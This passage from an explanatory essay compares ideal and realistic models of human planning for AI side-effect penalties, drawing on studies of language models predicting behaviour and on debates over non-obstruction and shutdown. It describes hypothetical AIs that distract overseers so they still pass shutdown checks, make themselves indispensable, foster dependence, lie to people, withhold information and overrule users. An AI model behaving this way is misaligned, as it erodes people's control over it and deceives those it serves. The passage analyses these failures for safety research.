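Some newer evidence favours Centaur. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents designed experiments, ran them on participants simulated by Centaur and developed theories from the results. The theories could generalize to ten experiments with real people. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on different data, 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people. Its predictions for new studies matched the spread of human answers 26% better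 than before the training. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes a method called GeCCo, in which a language model writes a psychological theory as a short program. These programs matched or beat Centaur, and a designer can read one to see its assumptions about people.

### Asking a language model

The third source needs no new data. The AI describes the situation to a general-purpose language model, possibly itself, and asks what a person would do.

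*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 9,831 choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or a coin flip for $10. The researchers asked models to predict what people had chosen, then compared the predictions with the real choices and with the choices of someone who always takes the gamble with the higher expected value. The table gives the correlations when the models reasoned step by step before answering.

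| Source of the predictions | Correlation with the higher expected value | Correlation with people's real choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |

GPT-4o predicted people's choices as if they calculated expected value almost perfectly, but their actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the higher expected value. When Liu and colleagues asked it to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were closer to what the humans had chosen.

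Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were less rational but mostly no more accurate, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. So a designer can't fix the problem just by having the model skip that reasoning.

People make a similar mistake about each other. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues showed language models 47 choices and asked how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with the human participants' ranking, and both were close to the ranking predicted by a theory that treats the chooser as rational. A designer who judges a robot's model of the residents by whether it looks reasonable may therefore approve one that treats them as more rational than they are.

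The models in that study date from 2024. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) used a guessing game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the winner is closest to a set fraction of the average, say two thirds. If people guess at random, the average is about 50 and the best answer is 33. If everyone works that out, the best answer is 22, and so on down to 0. The five models tested included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*. They expected human opponents, whether first-year students or experienced scientists, to reason through too many of these steps. They often lost by playing "too smart", as HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* puts it.

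Studies from 2026 mostly test what models choose for themselves rather than what they predict others will choose. The results still matter if the robot asks a model to play the resident. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, gave 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, 140,000 choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. Describing the purchase as a treat made every model more likely to pick the expensive one, as it does with people. People do this because they pay less attention to price and more to quality, but only 26% of the combinations of model and description showed both shifts. Larger models and longer reasoning didn't reliably bring the results closer to human behaviour.

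Other results depend on the type of task. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) finds that models that reason before answering maximise expected gains unless told otherwise. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) find that more advanced models answer questions about preferences more like humans do, but often answer questions about beliefs rationally. If a penalty used such a model, its estimates might be realistic about whether a resident likes tea but too optimistic about whether the resident will work out where the mugs have gone.

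Language models can still be useful predictors. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports that one correctly predicted the outcomes of 78% of 276 real-world economics experiments, though it was less reliable on topics such as ethnicity and social norms. A method like this might have predicted that fewer people would apply for benefits after an office closed. Predicting how many fewer is harder, and the size of a penalty depends on that number.

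In *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, Gao, Han and Liang (2026) calculate how many real observations an ordinary statistical model would need to predict as well as a language model does. This can help decide when to collect data instead of relying on the language model. The statistical model needed data from about 600 people to match it at predicting who owns a home, but only about 20 for hourly wages. If predicting how residents look for things is more like predicting wages, a robot that has watched a few dozen searches in its own building could do better than a language model with no data from that building.

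### What averages hide

Suppose 90 people walk round a robot's pallet and lose 1 point each, while 10 people never find another way and lose 80 points each. The mean loss is (90 × 1 + 10 × 80)/100, or 8.9, but nobody loses that amount. A model that predicts only the most common behaviour is even worse, because it estimates everyone's loss as 1.

The mean is the right figure for a designer who cares only about the total. But if the robot could instead leave the pallet where all 100 people would lose 9, a penalty based on the mean would favour the first place by a tenth of a point, and ten people would be worse off for it. A designer who objects to this can give more weight to whoever has least, as Heitzig and Potham's formula for aggregating across people does, or guard against the worst case over several models of the bystander, but both approaches require knowing that the ten people exist.

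Averaging people before calculating their losses causes a separate error. In the example of the clinic's ten-door shortcut, suppose half the patients get each door right 99% of the time and the other half 60%. If the corridor is blocked, the first group loses about 3 and the second about 89, for a mean of 46. A designer who fits one model to everybody gets a modeled patient who is right 79.5% of the time and loses about 80. A penalty based on that loss is far too high for the patients as a whole and too low for the second group.

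Some models preserve differences between people. Binz and colleagues found that in a two-step decision task, some simulated participants planned ahead while others repeated choices that had been rewarded, much as the real participants did. General-purpose language models seem to lose more of this variety. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compared people with frontier models in a simple game about racing to develop AI, and the models' strategies were more extreme and less varied. Claude Sonnet 5 did, however, respond mainly to the opponent's last move, as people did.

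The data can also exclude some people before anyone fits a model. Carroll and colleagues discarded recordings of Overcooked games with very low scores. That makes sense when training a cooking partner, but the designer of a side-effect penalty most needs to know about the players who were struggling. The 60 people in the later experiment were all between 20 and 59, so it included no children or people of retirement age.

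### Children, newcomers and disabled people

A child may be unable to read the signs in the corridor. A newcomer can read them but knows no other route, and a regular visitor might not notice if they disappeared. The average visitor's routes are a poor guide to what the robot should leave alone for them.

Disabled people can differ from the average in what they can physically do, in how they find their way, or both. If the robot leaves its pallet on a ramp beside a staircase, most visitors lose nothing, but a wheelchair user can't get into the building. Optimal value reflects this loss if the designer calculates it for someone who uses a wheelchair. But a blind visitor who has memorised the way to the lift may get lost if the robot moves a row of chairs across it. An ideal planner with full knowledge would walk round the chairs even if it couldn't see, so the penalty can reflect this harm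 only if it uses a model of how the visitor finds the way.

Language models have trouble simulating people with less knowledge than their own. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) tested how well models could estimate the difficulty of exam questions for students. Larger models weren't reliably better, and telling a model to answer as a weak student didn't stop it from using knowledge the student would lack. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) found that models overestimated how often learners would get each step of a problem right. Giving the models more context made their imitations of learners even tidier and less realistic. Both studies are about schoolwork, but a newcomer looking for the clinic is also a learner, and a robot with the same bias would expect that person to find it without the signs. The 2025 paper suggests, but does not test, that examples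 of real students' mistakes might help.

Evidence about disabled people is thinner. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (2026) asked language models and human experts to rate how well people with these disorders function and to decide whether they need long-term assistance. Neither the models' decisions nor the experts' consistently followed from their ratings. The study doesn't directly address routes through a building, but it suggests that a robot shouldn't infer what a person needs from a general description of a disability, and that asking a professional may not settle this either.

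Carroll and colleagues suggest that an AI could learn several models of different people and pick the one that best fits whoever it is working with. That could work for two cooks in the same kitchen. But a robot carrying a pallet often has to put it down before it can tell whether the next person to arrive will be a nurse who knows every door or a child looking for the way out.

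## Does a realistic planner make a safer standard than an ideal one?

A penalty based on an accurate model of how bystanders plan would no longer leave out the loss of the clinic's signposted corridor. But an AI that relies on such a model treats people's mistakes as fixed, which causes problems that assuming an ideal planner doesn't. AI safety researchers Alex Turner and Joe Collman debated the problems with both approaches after Turner proposed a condition called non-obstruction in 2020.

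### Non-obstruction

Turner's condition concerns whether switching an AI on leaves people less able to get what they might want. Given a set of possible goals, an AI is non-obstructive if, for every goal g in the set,

V(on, g) ≥ V(off, g)

V is the value under the person's own policy for that goal. The condition therefore compares what the person would achieve with the AI running to what they would achieve without it. It resembles a side-effect penalty that uses a realistic V and a world without the AI as its baseline, except that it forbids losses instead of penalizing them.

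In Turner's example, a person who leaves the AI off can choose between doughnuts and dogs. If they switch it on, the AI chooses for them, with pancakes as a third option. An AI that always picks pancakes helps someone who likes pancakes best but obstructs anyone who prefers doughnuts or dogs. Because the AI has a single policy and doesn't know what the person wants, it can satisfy the condition for many goals only by leaving the person some control. Turner used this to explain why people would want an AI to be corrigible, meaning that it lets them correct it and doesn't manipulate them.

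Turner includes people's cognitive limits in V because the harm an AI can do depends on how capable the people around it are. If people were far more intelligent than a superintelligent AI that cared only about making paperclips, switching it on might hardly matter, since they could stop it. Real people probably couldn't, but a definition that assumed they planned ideally might still count this AI as harmless.

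With realistic policies, the condition can also cover manipulation. Turner imagines someone who asks an AI which shoes to buy and ends up with the blue pair whatever they wanted at the start. If they wanted brown shoes, the value under their own policy falls. V* wouldn't fall, because an ideal planner who knew everything relevant would ignore the bad advice.

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) give a formal version of non-obstruction for an AI that a person can ask to shut down. In their version, a change in the person's goals comes with a change in behaviour. They call the person vigilant if he or she asks for a shutdown whenever, on the information available, letting the AI continue would be worse. They prove that an AI obeys shutdown requests and ensures that the person is vigilant if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change of goals and behaviour that doesn't undermine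 the person's vigilance.

People can be vigilant while knowing very little, if they ask for a shutdown every time. If they know more about the AI's plans, they can ask less often and still be vigilant. An ideal planner who knows everything relevant is always vigilant, so a designer who assumed one would only need to check that the AI obeys. The AI could then distract its real overseer and still pass that check. Carey and Everitt warn that, in some circumstances, even one lapse in vigilance leaves the person worse off than if they had controlled the AI.

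Their version compares letting the AI continue with shutting it down, so an AI can pass the test by making itself indispensable. Suppose a robot takes down the signs in the clinic's corridor and then guides each patient itself. Letting it continue is much better than shutting it down, because the patients would be lost without it. Turner's baseline is a world where nobody switched the robot on, and the signs are still up in that world.

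### If the AI assumes that people plan well

Collman's critique starts with an AI that checks the condition using a model of people who optimise well. Such an AI may put people in a position that is excellent for anyone who makes no mistakes and disastrous for everyone else. Collman describes this position as a knife-edge between chasms, where the AI can blame people for falling.

Suppose a robot replaces the clinic's signposted corridor with a narrow catwalk that takes only 3 minutes. An ideal planner now gets 97 instead of 96, so the robot satisfies the condition. Real patients used to get 90 from the corridor. They don't realise how dangerous the catwalk is, and one in 100 falls off, which is worth −10,000. Their average is now 0.99 × 97 − 0.01 × 10,000, or about −4. The robot would still satisfy the condition if a fall were a thousand times worse, because the ideal planner never falls.

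### If the AI assumes that people make mistakes

Turner's definition addresses the problem of assuming an ideal planner by modeling the planner's mistakes. Collman argues that the AI must then match the results of those mistakes, because some of them happen to serve somebody's goals.

In Collman's example, people without the AI rush to improve the world and accidentally turn it into a paradise for admirers of 1980s hairstyles. They would make the same error with any of many goals. The result is poor for nearly all of those goals, so an AI could easily do better. But it is perfect for the goal of a world devoted to 1980s hair, and a non-obstructive AI has to do at least as well for that goal too. If that result requires starting before people have thought carefully about what they want, the AI has to support the early start. It might even take irreversible steps, knowing that people would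 later regret them.

Turner found the example a little strange, since it requires people with very different goals to end up in the same odd place. He argued that people who seriously try to achieve a goal usually find a reasonable way to do it. Collman replied that if we could rely on people to optimise well for what they want, there would be no alignment problem. The disagreement is partly about how people will use very powerful technology, so studies of mazes and pharmacies can't settle it.

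Collman also gives a more ordinary example. People don't yet know whether they want P or Q, and they follow the same plan in either case. An AI knows of a compromise that is nearly as good for Q and much better for P. The table uses Collman's percentages and sets the best value for each goal to 100.

| | Value for P | Value for Q |
|---|---|---|
| Current plan | 40 | 100 |
| Compromise | 100 | 99 |

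If P and Q are equally likely, telling people about the compromise raises the average from 70 to 99.5 but lowers the value for Q by 1, so a strictly non-obstructive AI can't tell them.

Side-effect penalties that count losses but not gains have a milder version of this fault. If the AI speaks, it receives a small penalty for Q and no credit for P, so it stays silent unless its task gives it a reason to speak. A designer could let gains cancel losses, but then the kitchen robot could again make up for hindering the tea drinker by helping the baker.

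Turner pointed out that an AI can sometimes help with opposite goals at once, for example by giving people a lot of money and then shutting itself off. Collman answered that this depends on how people spend the money. Suppose they use it to run software with a hidden bug that makes it ignore minus signs. Anyone trying to reduce some quantity would then increase it instead, so the money would make things worse for them. The AI could tell everyone to stop and fix the bug first, but the delay would hurt people who did want the increase.

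### A baseline in which people know what the AI knows

Collman proposed a different baseline to remove the incentive to keep quiet. For each goal, the AI would have to do at least as well as people would do without it if they knew everything it knows. In the example of P and Q, informed people would choose the compromise, so the baseline becomes 100 for P and 99 for Q. An AI that says nothing fails this condition, because people who want P get only 40.

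Collman later came to doubt this idea because it amounts to telling the AI that people are better informed than they are. An AI that believes this can again put people in a position where they are safe only if they know what the AI knows. Collman concluded that assumptions of this kind avoid serious problems only if they are true.

This objection is strongest if the AI assumes the informed people both in the baseline and after it is on. If it assumes them only in the baseline and uses real people after it is on, the condition rules out the catwalk, because real patients fall off it. But the condition may then be impossible to satisfy. The AI would have to make real people do as well as if they had all its knowledge, which could mean teaching every patient the building's floor plan. A robot that had seen the code to a safe might also have to tell the code to anyone who could want the contents.

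### Allowing small losses

Turner suggested that an AI could count as non-obstructive if people kept at least 98% of what they would achieve without it, for every goal. Collman agreed that a small margin would deal with the likely cases. It would let people spend a long time thinking before they acted, even if acting at once would have been slightly better for some goal. The margin would also allow the AI to mention the compromise, since Q keeps 99% of its value, but it wouldn't give the AI a reason to do so.

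Collman didn't know how to work out what margin a given set of goals needs. Small margins can also add up. Suppose a hospital introduces 35 AI systems, one after another. Each passes the test but leaves patients able to achieve 2% less than they could just before it arrived. After the last one, patients can achieve less than half of what they could at the start (0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49).

Turner discusses a similar problem with systems that try to get people to click on advertisements. Each new system makes a world full of such systems only slightly worse, and a weak but helpful AI added at the end passes the test without restoring what people have lost. Turner proposes comparing the AI with a fixed earlier state of the world, such as the early 21st century, instead of its current state.

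### A way to analyse AI, or a rule for it to follow?

Turner's main reply was that non-obstruction is a way for people to analyse why they would want to be able to correct an AI, not a rule for the AI to follow. Turner compares it to Kepler's laws, which describe how planets move but aren't a method for getting to the moon. In this analysis, V is what people would really achieve. The AI has no model of people to exploit, and nobody has to write down how a person would pursue every goal, a task Turner accepts is impossible in practice.

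This seems a good defence of Turner's aim, but it doesn't help the designer of a side-effect penalty. The penalty is part of the AI's reward, so the AI needs some model of how people plan, and it will act on any errors in that model.

Carey and Everitt face the same difficulty when they turn their definitions into an algorithm. To check whether a person is vigilant, the AI needs to know what is really good for that person, and a designer who could specify this could simply tell the AI to pursue it. The algorithm also requires the AI to be cautious, meaning that shutting it down does no harm on average. To achieve this, they suggest attainable utility preservation and the future-task reward, because both can encourage small or reversible effects without requiring exact knowledge of what people value. Both measures use optimal value, so the ideal planner may still be useful when no trustworthy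 model of people is available.

### Options that people could use but probably won't

A realistic model may assign no value to an option that people are unlikely to use. Suppose patients always leave the clinic by the main entrance. On an ordinary day, the emergency exit at the back adds nothing to the value they get under their own policies, so a robot can stack boxes against it without penalty.

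The exit can be valuable even if it is rarely needed. If the chance of a fire that cuts off the main entrance is 1 in 10,000, and getting out is worth a million, then an exit that everyone would use in such a fire is worth 100. The model gives the exit no value if it leaves out fires, or if it predicts that people would run to the main entrance even then. Even if that prediction is right for most people, it could be a bad reason to block the exit, since a member of staff might direct them to it.

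Klassen and colleagues allow extra weight to be given to goals that nobody expects people to choose. This would protect unexpected goals, but not unexpected ways of reaching them. If the model predicts that people would fail to escape whether or not the exit is clear, then blocking the exit causes no loss in the model, however much weight the goal of escaping is given.

Optimal value does count the exit, because it measures what people could do instead of what they would do. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) studies an AI that can only give advice, and similarly defines a person's power as the best result they could guarantee for each possible goal, whatever the AI says. The definition assumes the person's best policy and the AI's worst messages, even if the AI would never send them. Oberman connects this with a republican idea of freedom, in which people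 are unfree if somebody else can interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. By that standard, people lose something when a robot blocks the exit, even if there is never a fire.

### People learn and forget

A model fitted to what people do today may underestimate what they could do after some practice. The board-game players planned more deeply over five sessions, and the Underground strike led some commuters to find better routes. A patient who gets 80% of the clinic's doors right has no use for the shortcut now, so a realistic penalty lets the robot block it. If the patient would eventually have learned the doors, every later visit would have been worth 96 instead of 90. To count this loss, the AI would have to predict how people learn as well as how they plan.

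People can also become more dependent. Oberman describes someone who starts asking an AI for driving directions, gradually stops checking them, and after a year can't work out the route alone. In the model, ε is the share of the person's behaviour that follows the AI's advice, and it changes from one round to the next:

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly the AI's messages build reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If η is 0.1, δ is 0.02 and the person starts out independent, they follow the advice about 60% of the time after ten rounds, and the share levels off at about 83%. The AI may benefit from encouraging reliance. In one worked example, an AI that acts optimally never builds reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds but does in sessions of sixteen. A designer who tested the AI only in short sessions could therefore miss this behavior.

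As Oberman acknowledges, the model compares the outcome with what the person could originally do alone, and doesn't represent how unaided skills fade with disuse. A side-effect penalty with a realistic planner has to account for this fading. Suppose a robot guides patients to the clinic in person for a year, and they forget how to find the corridor. If the penalty compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, and the robot keeps its model of the patients up to date, it can then block the corridor without penalty. The penalty protects the patients less because the robot has made them worse at planning.

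A designer could instead compare with a world in which the robot never arrived. The penalty would then count the loss, but the robot would have to estimate how well people would find their way if they had never relied on it. Using optimal value avoids this problem, because an ideal planner's skill doesn't depend on practice.

Heitzig and Potham suggest making an AI assume a small probability that it will break down or even turn against people, which would give it a reason to keep people able to manage without it. They also expect that a robot maximising their measure of human power would teach people useful skills. A penalty that counts only losses does not reward teaching, but with the right baseline it could discourage the robot from letting skills fade.

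### Changing what people believe

If V depends on what people believe, an AI can raise it by changing their beliefs. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their robot might deceive people about one another when the truth would reduce what they can achieve. For example, suppose two neighbours share a path, and each would stop clearing it if they knew the other would carry on regardless. The robot could tell each neighbour, "If you miss a single week, the other will give up for good." Both then keep clearing the path, so the lie increases what they can achieve.

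Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that this is undesirable, since the robot would do it only when it increased people's combined power. They suggest that a designer who objects could penalize the difference between what people believe about each other and what the robot predicts they will do. The penalty would discourage lies and encourage the robot to share its predictions.

A side-effect penalty that counted only losses wouldn't reward the robot for this lie, but the robot could still use the lie to cancel a loss it had caused to the same goal. If it had dumped gravel on the path, it could reduce its penalty by frightening the neighbours into clearing the path more often. With V* and full knowledge, lying wouldn't reduce the penalty, but the penalty wouldn't discourage it either.

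An AI can also gain by giving people less information. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, a person chooses between two options for a computer command. The wrong option is worth 0, and the right one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. An assistant can show the person a full manual with the exact values or a short summary that shows only which option is better. An ideal planner chooses correctly with either and gets 4 on average.

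Now suppose the person chooses Boltzmann-rationally with β_h = 1. With the summary, they choose between options with expected values of 4 and 0, and pick the better one 98% of the time. With the manual, they pick the better option 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7, but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1.

| What the assistant shows | Chance of choosing correctly | Average value |
|---|---|---|
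| Full manual | 87% | 3.86 |
| Short summary | 98% | 3.93 |

The assistant therefore shows the summary, even though it shares the person's goals and has no private information. Emmons and colleagues prove that such situations exist for every positive β_h. The manual's length plays no part in their calculation, although they motivate the example with the plausible point that people are more likely to misread a long manual. The modelled person does worse with the manual because they become careless on learning that little is at stake. So an assistant could withhold information because of a quirk in the model rather than because the information would confuse anyone.

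The incentive grows as the modelled person gets less rational. Emmons and colleagues simulated a person choosing among five products, each with two attributes. The person sees one attribute of every product, while the assistant sees the other attribute of two products and can hide products from the person. When the person chooses almost at random, the assistant does best by hiding four of the five, effectively making the choice itself. When the person is more rational, hiding too many products destroys useful information that only the person has.

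Carey and Everitt similarly note that an AI designed to learn and serve a person's goals may ignore the person's instructions if the person isn't very rational. A model that exaggerates people's mistakes can therefore give an AI a reason to overrule them.

The opposite error can also lower a robot's penalty, for example when its model wrongly predicts that patients will cope with a blocked corridor. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could lead an AI to this kind of "wishful thinking" about how people behave. Unless the designer trains the model separately from the reward, training may favour predictions that lower the penalty, whether or not they are true.

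### Charging for the larger loss

A designer doesn't have to choose between the two planners. As an illustration, suppose the AI pays for whichever loss is larger:

charge = the larger of (loss in V*) and (loss in Vᵖ)

With V* and Vᵖ as before, the table applies this rule to the clinic, including the catwalk.

| What the robot does | Ideal planner's loss | Real patient's loss | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
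| Blocks the shortcut | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Blocks the corridor | 0 | about 80 | about 80 |
| Replaces the corridor with the catwalk | 0 | about 94 | about 94 |

The ranking is now right, so the robot leaves the pallet at the entrance to the shortcut if both places suit its task equally well. The rule also protects the emergency exit, because an ideal planner would use the exit in a fire.

The rule still protects a shortcut that nobody uses. Suppose β, the weight of the penalty, is 1, and the robot could leave the pallet in a loading bay instead but would lose 4 on its own task. The robot accepts that loss to avoid a penalty of 6, although no patient would have noticed a pallet in the shortcut. Penalizing only a tenth of the ideal planner's loss would stop this, since 0.6 is less than 4, but it would also remove nine tenths of the protection for the emergency exit.

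If the model of the patient is accurate, the identity for the planning shortfall implies that the charge exceeds the real loss by at most the shortfall before the robot acts, since the shortfall afterward can't be negative. In the clinic, that limit is 6, and a designer could measure it before the robot arrived. The limit is less helpful for the drawer of odd parts, because the residents' shortfall there is the whole value of the doorbell they would never build.

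If the robot's model overestimates how well patients cope, the penalty can be too low, but it is never lower than a penalty based on optimal value alone.

Some of the other problems remain. The AI is still penalized for telling people about the compromise, because the value for Q falls by 1 under their own policy. It isn't penalized for the lie about the shared path, which lowers neither value. Once patients have forgotten the corridor, an up-to-date model shows no loss when the robot blocks it, so the penalty is 0, even though an ideal planner could still have used the shortcut.
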